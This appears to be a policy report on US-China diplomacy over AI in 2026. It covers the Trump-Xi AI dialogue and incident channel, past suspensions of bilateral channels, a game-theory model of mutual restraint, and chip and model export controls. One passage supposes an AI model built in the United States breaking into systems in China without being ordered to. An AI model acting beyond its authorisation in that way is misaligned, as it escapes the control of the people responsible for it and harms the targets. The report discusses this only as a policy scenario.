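Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and on the day a new US rule on AI chips took effect. Bessent's report of an understanding on military decisions came from this meeting. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate AI regulation for safety and would work on it together, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump also said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

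Those remarks went further than the September text, which contains nothing about regulation. But they were Trump's description of a private conversation, and China's account of the meeting included only Xi's general statement about keeping AI under human control.

There is no good evidence that the AI exchange due in November took place as a separate session. EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no date for one by 17 November, and CNA's account of the summit describes the presidents' remarks on AI but no meeting of the new dialogue. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi had created in May to manage tariff cuts, held its first meeting by video on 13 November.

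The presidents' conversation may have been the exchange. In September The Korea Times interpreted the American reference to a next exchange as meaning the leaders' meeting, and Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Officials could also have met without announcing it. But if the summit replaced the session, the two sides met the dialogue's only deadline without holding a working meeting where officials could have settled who answers the phone.

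Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of AI safety talks had probably fallen that autumn after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit thought the summit's main purpose was to keep the two sides talking.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in December, at Trump's Doral resort in Miami, where he and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year. In the Chinese list from September, the two presidents only state their intention to attend. A new AI agreement looks unlikely there, since the United States used a G20 innovation meeting in September to urge other members not to write rules for the technology. Trump and Xi could more easily set a date for the next session of the dialogue or name the officials who will run the channel. Their trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, is a more urgent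 subject.

### What the presidents say about AI rules

Trump argued against rules for AI in the week of the September agreement. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. On the morning of his talks with Xi he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). After the summit he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its AI to China, which he said was at least a year behind, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

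Roytburg took this as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy do not fully match. In a Chinese summary relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump sounded different in private, telling Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that their countries should maintain a dialogue and cooperate more.

So far, there has been little contradiction in Trump approving a dialogue and a communication line while opposing regulation, because neither restricts any model. Avoiding a conflict will be harder once the channel has to work, because Washington would then need the domestic reporting rules that Triolo described. In June Trump ordered a framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of advanced models before release, but it was voluntary, and Chen reported in September that the government had not yet published the criteria.

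Xi sounded more favorable to regulation but committed China to just as little. He said at the White House that both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. Roytburg noted that speakers at the UN Security Council had used nearly the same language the day before, and suggested that this wording let Beijing present itself as the responsible party while Trump rejected rules.

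Controlling AI does not necessarily require slowing its development, and Beijing has rejected a slowdown. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for stricter regulation of frontier AI, which he said would need American and Chinese cooperation. Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei of trying to give the United States the advantage.

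Trump was therefore partly right that China shared his position. At the G20 innovation meeting where Washington argued against new rules, China signed the Carolina Principles, which discourage regulation aimed specifically at AI. But around that time China's internet regulator publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks", and in July Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most powerful models. A blog affiliated with state media said that any limits on frontier models should apply equally to American and Chinese ones. Beijing seems to take the danger seriously, but it is unwilling to accept a limit that would leave American companies ahead.

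In his talks with Trump, Xi also said the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He was probably referring at least partly to US export controls. Looser chip controls were one of his main requests that week, and more chips would help Chinese companies build advanced models faster.

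## What political crises do to official talks

By 12 September 2026, China had told the United States that it would cancel Xi's White House visit, then less than two weeks away, if Washington approved new arms sales to Taiwan first, according to The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). The summit went ahead and produced the AI dialogue and the incident channel. If China had cancelled it over a missile sale, the two governments might not have agreed to either.

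### How a dispute closes a channel

Governments usually suspend official talks after something goes wrong elsewhere in the relationship, such as a collision at sea or an arms sale. The offended government wants to show its anger without starting a fight, so it halts talks that it thinks the other side values more. When the other side asks to resume them, the offended government can demand something in return or choose the date. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2014), a history written for the US Congress, describes "repeated cycles" in which China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), suspended exchanges and then used the timing of their return as leverage. It did so after US arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and January 2010.

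Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, had the same experience when he wanted to visit Beijing in the summer of 2026. China indicated that it could not approve the trip until Trump decided what to do about a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, according to Mint's *China blocks Pentagon official's Beijing visit over $14 billion US arms package*, which cites the Financial Times. Publicly, China's foreign ministry said only that its opposition to arms sales was "consistent, clear and firm" (Gokce 2026, *US plans to send high-level security delegation to China*).

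Analysts differed slightly over what Beijing wanted. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, expected it to use the prospect of visits to press Trump to delay, divide or shrink the arms package. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA specialist on China, thought Beijing knew that Trump would not end arms sales and mainly wanted to spare Xi an embarrassing announcement before his trip to Washington. Trump was bargaining too, saying he was holding the weapons "in abeyance" and calling them a "very good negotiating chip".

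In August, Sing Tao Daily reported that Beijing's anger over arms sales was still holding up Colby's visit. During the same months, officials kept preparing the AI talks and a deal to cut tariffs. Beijing was delaying a visit the Pentagon had requested while keeping meetings it wanted itself, which suggests it held up the visit to gain leverage, not simply out of anger.

Calling off a meeting does a government almost no immediate harm. It breaks no treaty, an official can reverse it with a phone call, and few people at home complain, because nobody's livelihood depends on the meeting. A tariff, by contrast, hurts the government's own importers, and a show of force can end in a collision. Any harm from cancelling talks comes later, if a crisis breaks out and the officials who have to manage it have never met.

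Military talks may also have mattered less to China from the start. A 1999 Center for Naval Analyses study, as summarized by Kan, found that the Pentagon wanted to begin with low-level contacts and build toward strategic agreement, while the PLA wanted that agreement first and treated military ties as a political tool. Kurt Campbell, a former US official, argued in 2014 that the United States deters by displaying its strength, while China deters by keeping others uncertain. If he is right, the PLA loses little by staying away from talks and might even gain. Critics of the Pentagon also complained that its eagerness for meetings showed Beijing that meetings were the thing to withhold.

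In principle, the United States rejects linking official talks to other disputes. Michael Schiffer, a Pentagon official, said in 2011 that military contacts should not be used as a reward or a punishment. China has been more open about making the link. In 2021 Wang Yi, its foreign minister, told John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, that climate cooperation was like an oasis that the desert around it, meaning the wider relationship, would sooner or later swallow.

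Both governments still tie talks to other disputes. A leader who carries on as normal after a public affront looks weak at home, and most other responses are more dangerous than suspending talks. Chinese statements also tend to blame a halt on the United States for spoiling the atmosphere, which lets Beijing make talks conditional without admitting that it is bargaining.

### When the United States walked out

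The United States imposed the longest suspension of official talks. On 5 June 1989, the day after Chinese troops crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square, President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales and visits between military leaders. He targeted the military because soldiers had used force against the protesters. When reporters asked about economic sanctions, he replied that he did not want to hurt the Chinese people, and that trade had encouraged their demand for freedom (Bush 1989, *George H.W. Bush, Press Conference, June 5, 1989*). On 20 June his press secretary, Fitzwater (1989), announced that the United States was suspending all high-level exchanges with the Chinese government.

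Bush did not keep to his ban on high-level talks with China. He sent Brent Scowcroft, his national security adviser, to Beijing in secret in July and again in December, when the trip became public. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Bush's Cynical China Syndrome* accused his administration of deceit. By announcing a ban, Bush had made it politically damaging at home to hold talks he thought necessary.

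Military exchanges resumed only in the autumn of 1993, under President Bill Clinton. Kan writes that they never regained the closeness of the 1980s, when the two countries cooperated against the Soviet Union. The episode shows that the United States also suspends official contacts over political crises, although in this case the contacts were directly connected to the crisis, since the army that Bush refused to meet had carried out the shooting.

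In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan, an island in southern China. The fighter's pilot died, and China detained the American plane's 24 crew members for 11 days after their emergency landing. A Pentagon memo then outlined a suspension of military contacts. The White House objected, so Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, approved contacts case by case instead and ruled out ship visits and social events. The main annual defense talks did not resume until late 2002.

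The practice continued under later presidents. In May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew an invitation for China's navy to join RIMPAC, a large naval exercise near Hawaii, to protest Chinese weapons on disputed islands in the South China Sea.

### The eight measures of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan at the start of August 2022. On 5 August China responded with a numbered list, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It canceled three channels, all of them military:

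- a talk between theater commanders, the officers who run each country's forces in a region
- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, a regular meeting of defense officials
- meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, on safety at sea and in the air

China suspended five civilian channels with the United States: cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime and counternarcotics, and talks on climate change.

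The ministry did not explain how "canceling" a channel differed from "suspending" it, and although "canceling" sounds more final, the three canceled military channels all resumed. The ministry also gave no conditions for resuming any of the channels on the list. Biden's officials ran the American side of every one of them, but Pelosi led one chamber of Congress and did not answer to him. Beijing was therefore punishing the executive branch for something a leader of the legislature had done.

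Some later accounts add to the ministry's list. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, for example, reports that China also suspended the military hotline. The ministry did not list the hotline, and it did not suspend trade talks.

Climate talks resumed after about three months, when Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022. At the Woodside summit, about 15 months after the halt, the presidents welcomed the resumption of the policy talks, the maritime meetings, calls between theater commanders and cooperation on drugs, according to the White House. Its account does not mention cooperation on returning immigrants or on legal assistance. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to resume high-level military-to-military communication* (2023) added that the military contacts would resume "on the basis of equality and respect", a phrase that is not in the White House account.

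When China resumed the drug cooperation it had suspended over Taiwan, it obtained a clear concession on an unrelated issue. The day after the summit, the US Commerce Department removed a Chinese police forensic institute from its trade blacklist, where it had been since 2020 over alleged abuses of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The State Department linked the decision to China's willingness to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

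It is harder to identify a concession that restored the military channels. Between March and October 2023, one obstacle was that China's defense minister, Li Shangfu, was under US sanctions, which Beijing wanted lifted before he would hold talks with his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. Washington kept the sanctions. Xi then dismissed Li for other reasons, and Li's successor was not under US sanctions.

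Talks also took time to resume after the two governments agreed to restart them. Policy talks resumed in January 2024 and maritime meetings in April, but a Chinese theater commander did not speak to his American counterpart until September, more than two years after the halt. The AI dialogue began as part of this broader effort to restore contact. In an April 2024 phone call, Biden and Xi reviewed AI together with military communication, drugs and climate, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Call with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

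### The balloon

A second crisis came while most of these channels were closed. In early February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Washington said it was for surveillance, and Beijing said it was for weather research. On 3 February Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, postponed a trip to Beijing shortly before he was due to leave. The next day an American fighter shot the balloon down, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between Austin and Wei Fenghe, then China's defense minister. China declined, the Pentagon's senior official for Asia told the Senate (Ratner 2023).

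The Washington Times (2023) reported that a spokesman for China's defense ministry said the "irresponsible and erroneous" American action had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Americans saw this as refusing a crisis call when it was most needed. But Washington had called off a diplomatic visit the day before. American officials would say that a crisis call is a precaution, whereas a visit is a courtesy. Beijing evidently did not accept that distinction or did not want to accept it.

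The two countries' defense chiefs next held a substantive conversation in April 2024, 14 months after the refused call. By then both Chinese ministers involved in the earlier disputes had left office, and Austin spoke to their successor, Dong Jun. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes the call as one of many contacts that officials were making to improve the relationship.

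The improvement did not keep the military channel open for long. Robertson (2024) reports in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that Dong declined to meet Austin in November 2024, the first such breakdown in a year. He declined less than a month after Washington approved about $2 billion of arms for Taiwan, even though Biden and Xi held a friendly meeting in Lima within days of his refusal.

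### The halt to arms control talks

According to VOA, American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control on 6 November 2023 for the first time in five years. The United States then offered further talks. On 17 July 2024, the Chinese foreign ministry said it had decided to "hold off" on a new round because of US arms sales to Taiwan (Liang 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*).

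The spokesman, Lin Jian, said that the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" and that "the responsibility fully lies with the US", according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). He called on Washington to respect China's interests and create the conditions for dialogue (TASS, *China suspends arms control talks with US*). The demand was not specific, so Washington could not know whether a smaller sale, a delay or only a complete stop would be enough. The State Department replied that China was following Russia in claiming that arms control could not proceed while the two sides had other quarrels.

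China may not have wanted the talks it suspended over the 2024 arms sales, so this may not be the simple case of linkage it appears to be. Its nuclear arsenal is much smaller than the American one and growing, which gives it reason to avoid discussing limits. Kan records that China also failed to follow up on a 2006 summit agreement to discuss nuclear arms. The arms sales gave Beijing a respectable reason to leave talks that it may have joined reluctantly. The same doubt applies whenever the less interested side suspends talks, because outsiders can see the reason a government announces but not what it would have done without the crisis.

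### Agreements and hotlines between the militaries

The two militaries have spent almost three decades building channels for emergencies. They signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998, two years after a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. It provided only for meetings, and set no rules for encounters between ships or aircraft and no procedure for communicating during a crisis.

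Even the meetings were difficult to hold, and none took place in 2007. The first joint exercise under the agreement, a search-and-rescue drill, took eight years to arrange. At a session in Honolulu in 2010, Americans complained about dangerous maneuvers by Chinese ships and aircraft. The PLA replied that accidents were not possible, and that if another collision happened, the United States would be to blame for operating there.

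People disagree about what these channels can do. If clashes come from misunderstanding, more talk should make them rarer. But Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official, argued that China was more interested in stopping American surveillance near its coast than in making it safe. If he is right, closing a channel does less harm than it seems to, because an open one would not have settled the dispute. The skeptics have a point about the surveillance flights, but talks have sometimes helped. In 2014 the Chinese and American navies, along with others, approved a code for unplanned encounters at sea, which China had blocked two years earlier.

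The collision of April 2001 tested the ordinary diplomatic channels. Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador, tried to contact China's foreign ministry that Sunday morning. "They weren't accepting any phone calls from us," he recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days*. An official saw him at seven in the evening, almost 12 hours after the collision. Prueher, a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific, had told a Chinese naval officer on a 1997 visit to China that he wished he had had the officer's phone number during the Taiwan Strait crisis.

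Darryl Johnson, then a senior State Department official, gave a partly innocent explanation in *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), an ADST oral history. The foreign ministry seemed to have no equivalent of the State Department's round-the-clock operations center, and most of China's leaders were out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. Johnson also found that the defense ministry did not consider itself bound by the foreign ministry's promises, and that work on a settlement almost stopped when President Jiang Zemin left for Latin America. After Jiang returned, the two sides agreed on a letter within about a day.

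The Pentagon proposed a dedicated hotline in 2004, but the PLA did not sign an agreement until 2008. In the line's first operational use, that May, an American admiral discussed relief deliveries after an earthquake in Sichuan. But when Chinese vessels harassed US surveillance ships in March 2009, the American defense secretary did not use it. According to Kan, the PLA did not really agree to use the line until 2011, and from 2013 American officials mostly used it for routine conversations. Campbell, by then Biden's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the couple of times the United States had used a hotline to China, it had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours" (South China Morning Post's *China watches for changes to US' Taiwan policy after Kurt Campbell's comments*).

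Staffing can fix a hotline that rings in an empty room, but not a deliberate refusal like the one in February 2023, when China's defense ministry considered the request and gave a reason for declining it. According to Fortune (2023), China's leaders deliberate slowly as a group, do not let generals improvise with a foreign rival, and suspect that Americans use hotlines to talk their way out of the consequences of their own actions. RSIS (2023) added that answering during a crisis might look like giving in too early, especially if Beijing thinks Washington caused the crisis.

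This matters for the AI incident channel. In a typical call, American officials would tell China that a model built in the United States had broken into something there, and assure them that nobody had ordered it to. Chinese leaders have tended to distrust calls of this kind, and better equipment would not change that.

Military contacts improved in 2026. In May, Pete Hegseth became the first US defense secretary to visit China since 2018. Around the start of September, Samuel Paparo, the head of US Pacific forces, met Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait. In a Chinese state media commentary, *Taiwan region must understand signals from the China-US theater commanders' meeting*, Hai (2026) called the meeting the resumption of face-to-face talks between theater commanders where the risks are greatest.

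On 2 and 3 November a working group on crisis communication met in Washington. It agreed on the importance of practical measures and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Pentagon calls the meeting annual, but the first was in October 2020, and Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reports that China counted this one as only the fourth. Neither side announced that the crisis memorandum promised in September was finished.

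### Climate and science

Cooperation on climate change depended heavily on a few people. Barack Obama and Xi announced joint targets in 2014 and helped bring about the Paris Agreement the following year. National-level cooperation largely stopped after Trump took office in 2017, then revived in 2021 under two envoys, Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, who had known each other for years.

The two climate envoys' relationship helps to explain why climate talks returned much sooner than military ones after August 2022. The envoys could resume as soon as their presidents allowed it, and in November 2023 they agreed to start a working group on cutting emissions during the 2020s. China also had its own reasons to talk, since it suffers from climate change and sells much of the equipment for reducing emissions. But both envoys left their posts early in 2024, and after Trump returned to office in January 2025,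 he began withdrawing the United States from the Paris Agreement for a second time. The official climate dialogue lapsed, as personal trust could not sustain it under a president who did not want it.

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the agreement on science and technology in January 1979, just after their countries established diplomatic relations. It allows government agencies on both sides to arrange joint research, and the two governments renewed it roughly every five years. It was in force during the 1999 embassy bombing in Belgrade, the EP-3 collision and Pelosi's visit, and China did not include it in the eight measures.

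The US-China Science and Technology Agreement was at risk when it came up for renewal. By 2023 many members of Congress thought that joint research was helping China's military and companies, and the Biden administration agreed to only two six-month extensions. The agreement expired in August 2024. The two governments signed a new five-year version in December, backdated to the expiry. It covers only basic research, adds rules on data sharing and researcher safety, and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI.

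The agreement may have survived because it had the support of working scientists and their agencies, which a meeting of generals lacks, and needed no summit to keep operating. Or it may have survived because it attracted little attention, so suspending it would have sent a weak signal. Renewing it required removing the subjects that the governments were competing over, and an agreement on AI risk could not do the same without losing its purpose.

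### How long the closures lasted

The table shows the time from each halt or refused call to the next meeting or conversation. For the science agreement, it shows the time from expiry to signature.

| Channel | Start | Shock | Months closed | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military exchanges | 1980 | Tiananmen crackdown, 1989; US halt | About 52 | Active; US defense secretary visited in May 2026 |
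| Maritime safety meetings | 1998 | Pelosi's visit, 2022 | 20 | Restored; met again in 2025 |
| Defense policy talks | 2006 | Pelosi's visit, 2022 | 17 | Restored in January 2024 |
| Theater commanders' talks | By 2022 | Pelosi's visit, 2022 | 25 | Commanders met in person in 2026 |
| Calls between defense chiefs | 2008 hotline | Balloon, 2023 | 14 | Restored in 2024; hotline little used |
| Climate talks | 2013, revived in 2021 | Pelosi's visit, 2022 | 3 | Lapsed in 2025 |
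| Nuclear arms control talks | Revived in November 2023 | Arms sales to Taiwan, 2024 | At least 6 | Still closed when Biden left office |
| Science and technology agreement | 1979 | None; expired during renegotiation | Under 4 | Narrower version runs to August 2029 |

Half of these channels closed because of Pelosi's visit, and most of those reopened because of the Woodside summit, so these four are closer to a single case than to separate ones. The other cases differ in almost every respect, including which government acted. There are too few cases to give a reliable average length of closure or to predict how long the next one will last. The table also leaves out China's 2014 suspension of a cyber working group and any meetings that officials postponed without announcing it.

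Most of the suspended channels reopened, generally after the two presidents met, though some took months longer. The next dispute can still disrupt a reopened channel, as when China's defense minister declined to meet US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin in Laos in November 2024. It is much harder to establish whether the closures did any harm. No war or fatal collision between the two militaries followed the 2022 halt, but that may have been luck, and nobody can say which incidents a working channel would have calmed.

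No political crisis has yet openly ended a dialogue on AI. The AI talks that began in Geneva did not end when arms control talks stopped in July 2024, but they later lapsed.

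## How competition over chips and models undermines restraint

Competition over AI is part of what the US and China discuss in their AI talks, so it would discourage restraint even in a year without an outside disruption such as a dispute over Taiwan. Both governments say they fear losing control of AI, but neither has agreed to develop it more slowly. Both may be sincere, because political scientists explained decades ago how two governments can fear the same outcome and still bring it about.

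### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) opens with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag and all eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but each will stay only if he expects the others to stay. A hunter who voices his doubts makes the others doubt him, so the hunt can fail even though everyone wanted it to succeed.

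Governments are in a harder position because a leader who means to keep a promise cannot bind the next leader. Much of what a state does to protect itself also makes other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could cut Germany off from its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain concluded that it could only be meant for attack.

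Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state can wait to see what its rival does if it has a margin of safety, but not if it expects a single loss to be fatal. Governments also misread each other. A government that knows its own intentions are peaceful may assume its rival knows this too, and take any objection as a sign of guilt. In 1949, for example, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the proverb that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them.

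American officials defend export controls on chips as a matter of national security. For China, the controls are "the key obstacle" to progress in AI, according to Daniel Remler, a former State Department official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). The same chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberattacks, so neither government can tell from the other's purchases how it intends to use them.

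Safety proposals raise the same suspicion. Before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that they could become another attempt to contain China, according to a column in Jewish World Review. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao blames the language of a race, which encourages officials to see even precautions as offensive moves.

That language also obscures the option of neither side building. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did. Trump left out the same possibility when he told the UN in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins".

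### Restraint as a repeated game

In the stag hunt, everyone likes joint success best. A government might instead prefer to race ahead while its rival holds back, in which case it faces a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard notation (Axelrod 2000), the payoffs from largest to smallest are T (temptation), for racing alone; R (reward), for mutual restraint; P (punishment), for mutual racing; and S (the "sucker's payoff"), for holding back while the other side races. If the two sides play only once, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get P, although both would have preferred R.

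In the 1980s Robert Axelrod, Robert Keohane and other scholars argued that states could cooperate without a world government to enforce their promises, as long as they expected to keep dealing with each other. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites. Each country leaves the other's satellites alone because it knows the other could shoot down its satellites in return.

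Suppose Washington and Beijing agree to hold back from a dangerous line of AI development, and that if either cheats, both race from then on. Let d be the weight a government gives to next year relative to this year, so that if d = 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90% as much as the same benefit now. Let q be the chance each year that an unrelated crisis, such as a clash over Taiwan, permanently ends the agreement. A benefit that depends on the agreement lasting until next year is then worth d(1 − q) times as much as the same benefit now.

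It is easiest to measure everything against permanent racing, which yields P every year. A government that cheats gains T − P once and nothing afterward. A government that keeps its promise gains R − P this year and again in every year that the arrangement survives. Discounted for time and risk, those gains add up to (R − P) / (1 − d(1 − q)). Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when this total is no smaller than T − P, which simplifies to:

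d(1 − q) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5, and restraint holds if the risk of a crisis is no more than about 44% a year. At that risk, the arrangement would last a little over two years on average. If T is 11 instead, for example because a government believes that winning the race would settle the whole rivalry, the right-hand side becomes 0.8 and the limit falls to about 11%. The government would then keep its promise only if it expected the arrangement to last nine years or more on average.

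So at a crisis risk of 20% a year, a government would keep its promise in the first case and break it in the second. The danger from AI is the same in both cases, and only the government's belief about the value of winning differs. Even a mistaken belief would have this effect. Political crises and technological competition therefore make each other worse, because the more a government values winning, the less crisis risk an arrangement can withstand.

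The payoffs may also differ between the two countries. An agreement to hold back would leave the trailing country in second place. If that lowers its R from 3 to 2 while T stays at 5, its limit drops from 44% to about 17%. The agreement needs both governments, so it can hold only up to the lower of their two limits. Trump talks as though T were enormous, while Chinese officials have reason to think R would be small for them.

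The sucker's payoff, S, matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to trust its rival, but it does not appear in the condition, which assumes that restraint has already begun. Jervis suggested dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that cheating on any one step gains little and does the victim little harm. That is difficult if both sides think the race will have a single winner.

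### What the model leaves out

Nobody can measure T for either government, so the percentages only illustrate how the quantities are related. The model also assumes that each side notices cheating within a year, which is doubtful for AI.

Other assumptions in the model are wrong in ways that partly offset each other. Crises are permanent in the model, but most of the channels that China and the United States suspended in the past reopened, so it may overstate the damage crises do. It probably also overstates how well the threat of punishment deters cheating, because two governments that are losing from a race have reason to negotiate again, and one that expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating. The model is least reliable in the case that worries people most, where a year's lead in AI would be decisive, because there might then be no later rounds in which to punish cheating.

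Even when the condition holds, restraint may not follow. If each government expects the other to race, racing is still its best response.

Fearon's more basic objection is that two states must agree on a deal before they can enforce it, and they usually rank the possible deals differently. Expecting to deal with each other for a long time makes a bargain easier to enforce, but it also makes each side hold out for better terms, because it will have to live with them for longer. The Geneva talks of 2024 failed at the bargaining stage, when Washington refused to negotiate over chips and Beijing insisted on including them. The two governments have never agreed to limit frontier models, so neither has cheated on such a limit. Events since 2025 show how competition affects what each government wants, but they provide little evidence of how an actual agreement would break down.

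Some precautions avoid the dilemma because a government prefers to take them whatever its rival does. The United States benefits from preventing criminals from stealing its most dangerous models, for example, even if Chinese companies leave theirs unprotected. The Carnegie Endowment applies the same reasoning to sharing safety techniques, arguing that if a method made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it.

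MacCarthy and Schonander take up a similar idea from Carnegie scholar Matt Sheehan, "parallel" action, in which neither government would make its precautions conditional on the other's. They see the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as an example, since each country already favored the policy and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

Agreements that commit each side only to what it would do anyway should survive a bad year in US-China relations, because neither side gains by breaking them. What each side would do anyway, though, depends partly on how valuable it thinks winning the AI race would be. A government that thinks it has years can easily accept a month of testing before releasing a model, but one that thinks a month could decide the race will want its rival to test first.

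### Chips and the rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted the chips China can buy and the machines it could use to make its own. According to Asia Times, Washington blocked the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced machines in 2019, banned exports of Nvidia's high-end processors in October 2022, and extended the limits to some older chipmaking machines a year later.

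Chinese companies found another way to use the best chips, which they could not buy. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" based in China, but it did not expressly say whether this covered renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies apparently could still rent time on the chips in foreign data centers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of the chips.

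In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set licensing requirements for advanced chips worldwide and for the trained parameters of some advanced models. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The administration also warned suppliers to be suspicious of data centers that trained models for Chinese companies.

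The trade truce of autumn 2025 ended an exchange much like the one in the spy satellite example. On 29 September Washington had extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted companies, as Swanson (2025) explains in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*. China responded with rare earth controls. The retaliation worked, and the punishment ended within weeks. But a year's progress in AI would be harder to undo than a licensing rule, which a government can suspend with a signature.

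On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold in the department's own units, and VOA's Ukrainian service puts it at about 330 advanced Nvidia chips. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Separately, shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need licenses, though CNA reports an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States.

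Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, had pushed for the rule for months. The Commerce Department said it was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The next day China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two presidents' consensus, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

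The Commerce Department, however, maintains that the 2023 restriction always covered renting. On that account, the United States was closing a loophole, but China considers the move a breach of trust. In the model, both players know what counts as defection, but the United States and China disagree about this for chips.

Beijing protested the US rule curbing its access to AI chips, but the rule's timing may have had little to do with the talks. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy for Biden, attributed the rule to the scandal over Nvidia chips diverted to China. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed domestic pressure and struggles between departments.

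### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

In June 2026 the competition moved from chips to models. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later, MacCarthy and Schonander write, the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

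The order came in a private letter from the Commerce Department. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that the order covered access from other countries and by foreigners inside the United States. He noted that the administration was not enforcing Biden's export controls on models but had now introduced its own.

The order was arguably a safety measure, since it kept many people from using a powerful hacking tool. But a Chinese bank that wanted to find flaws in its own software could not use Mythos 5, while approved American users could. Anthropic's program for repairing software had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Paul Triolo, the specialist in Chinese technology policy, said giving China such access was "politically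 radioactive" in Washington. The order thus made Americans safer but left Chinese organizations more exposed, a direct example of the security dilemma.

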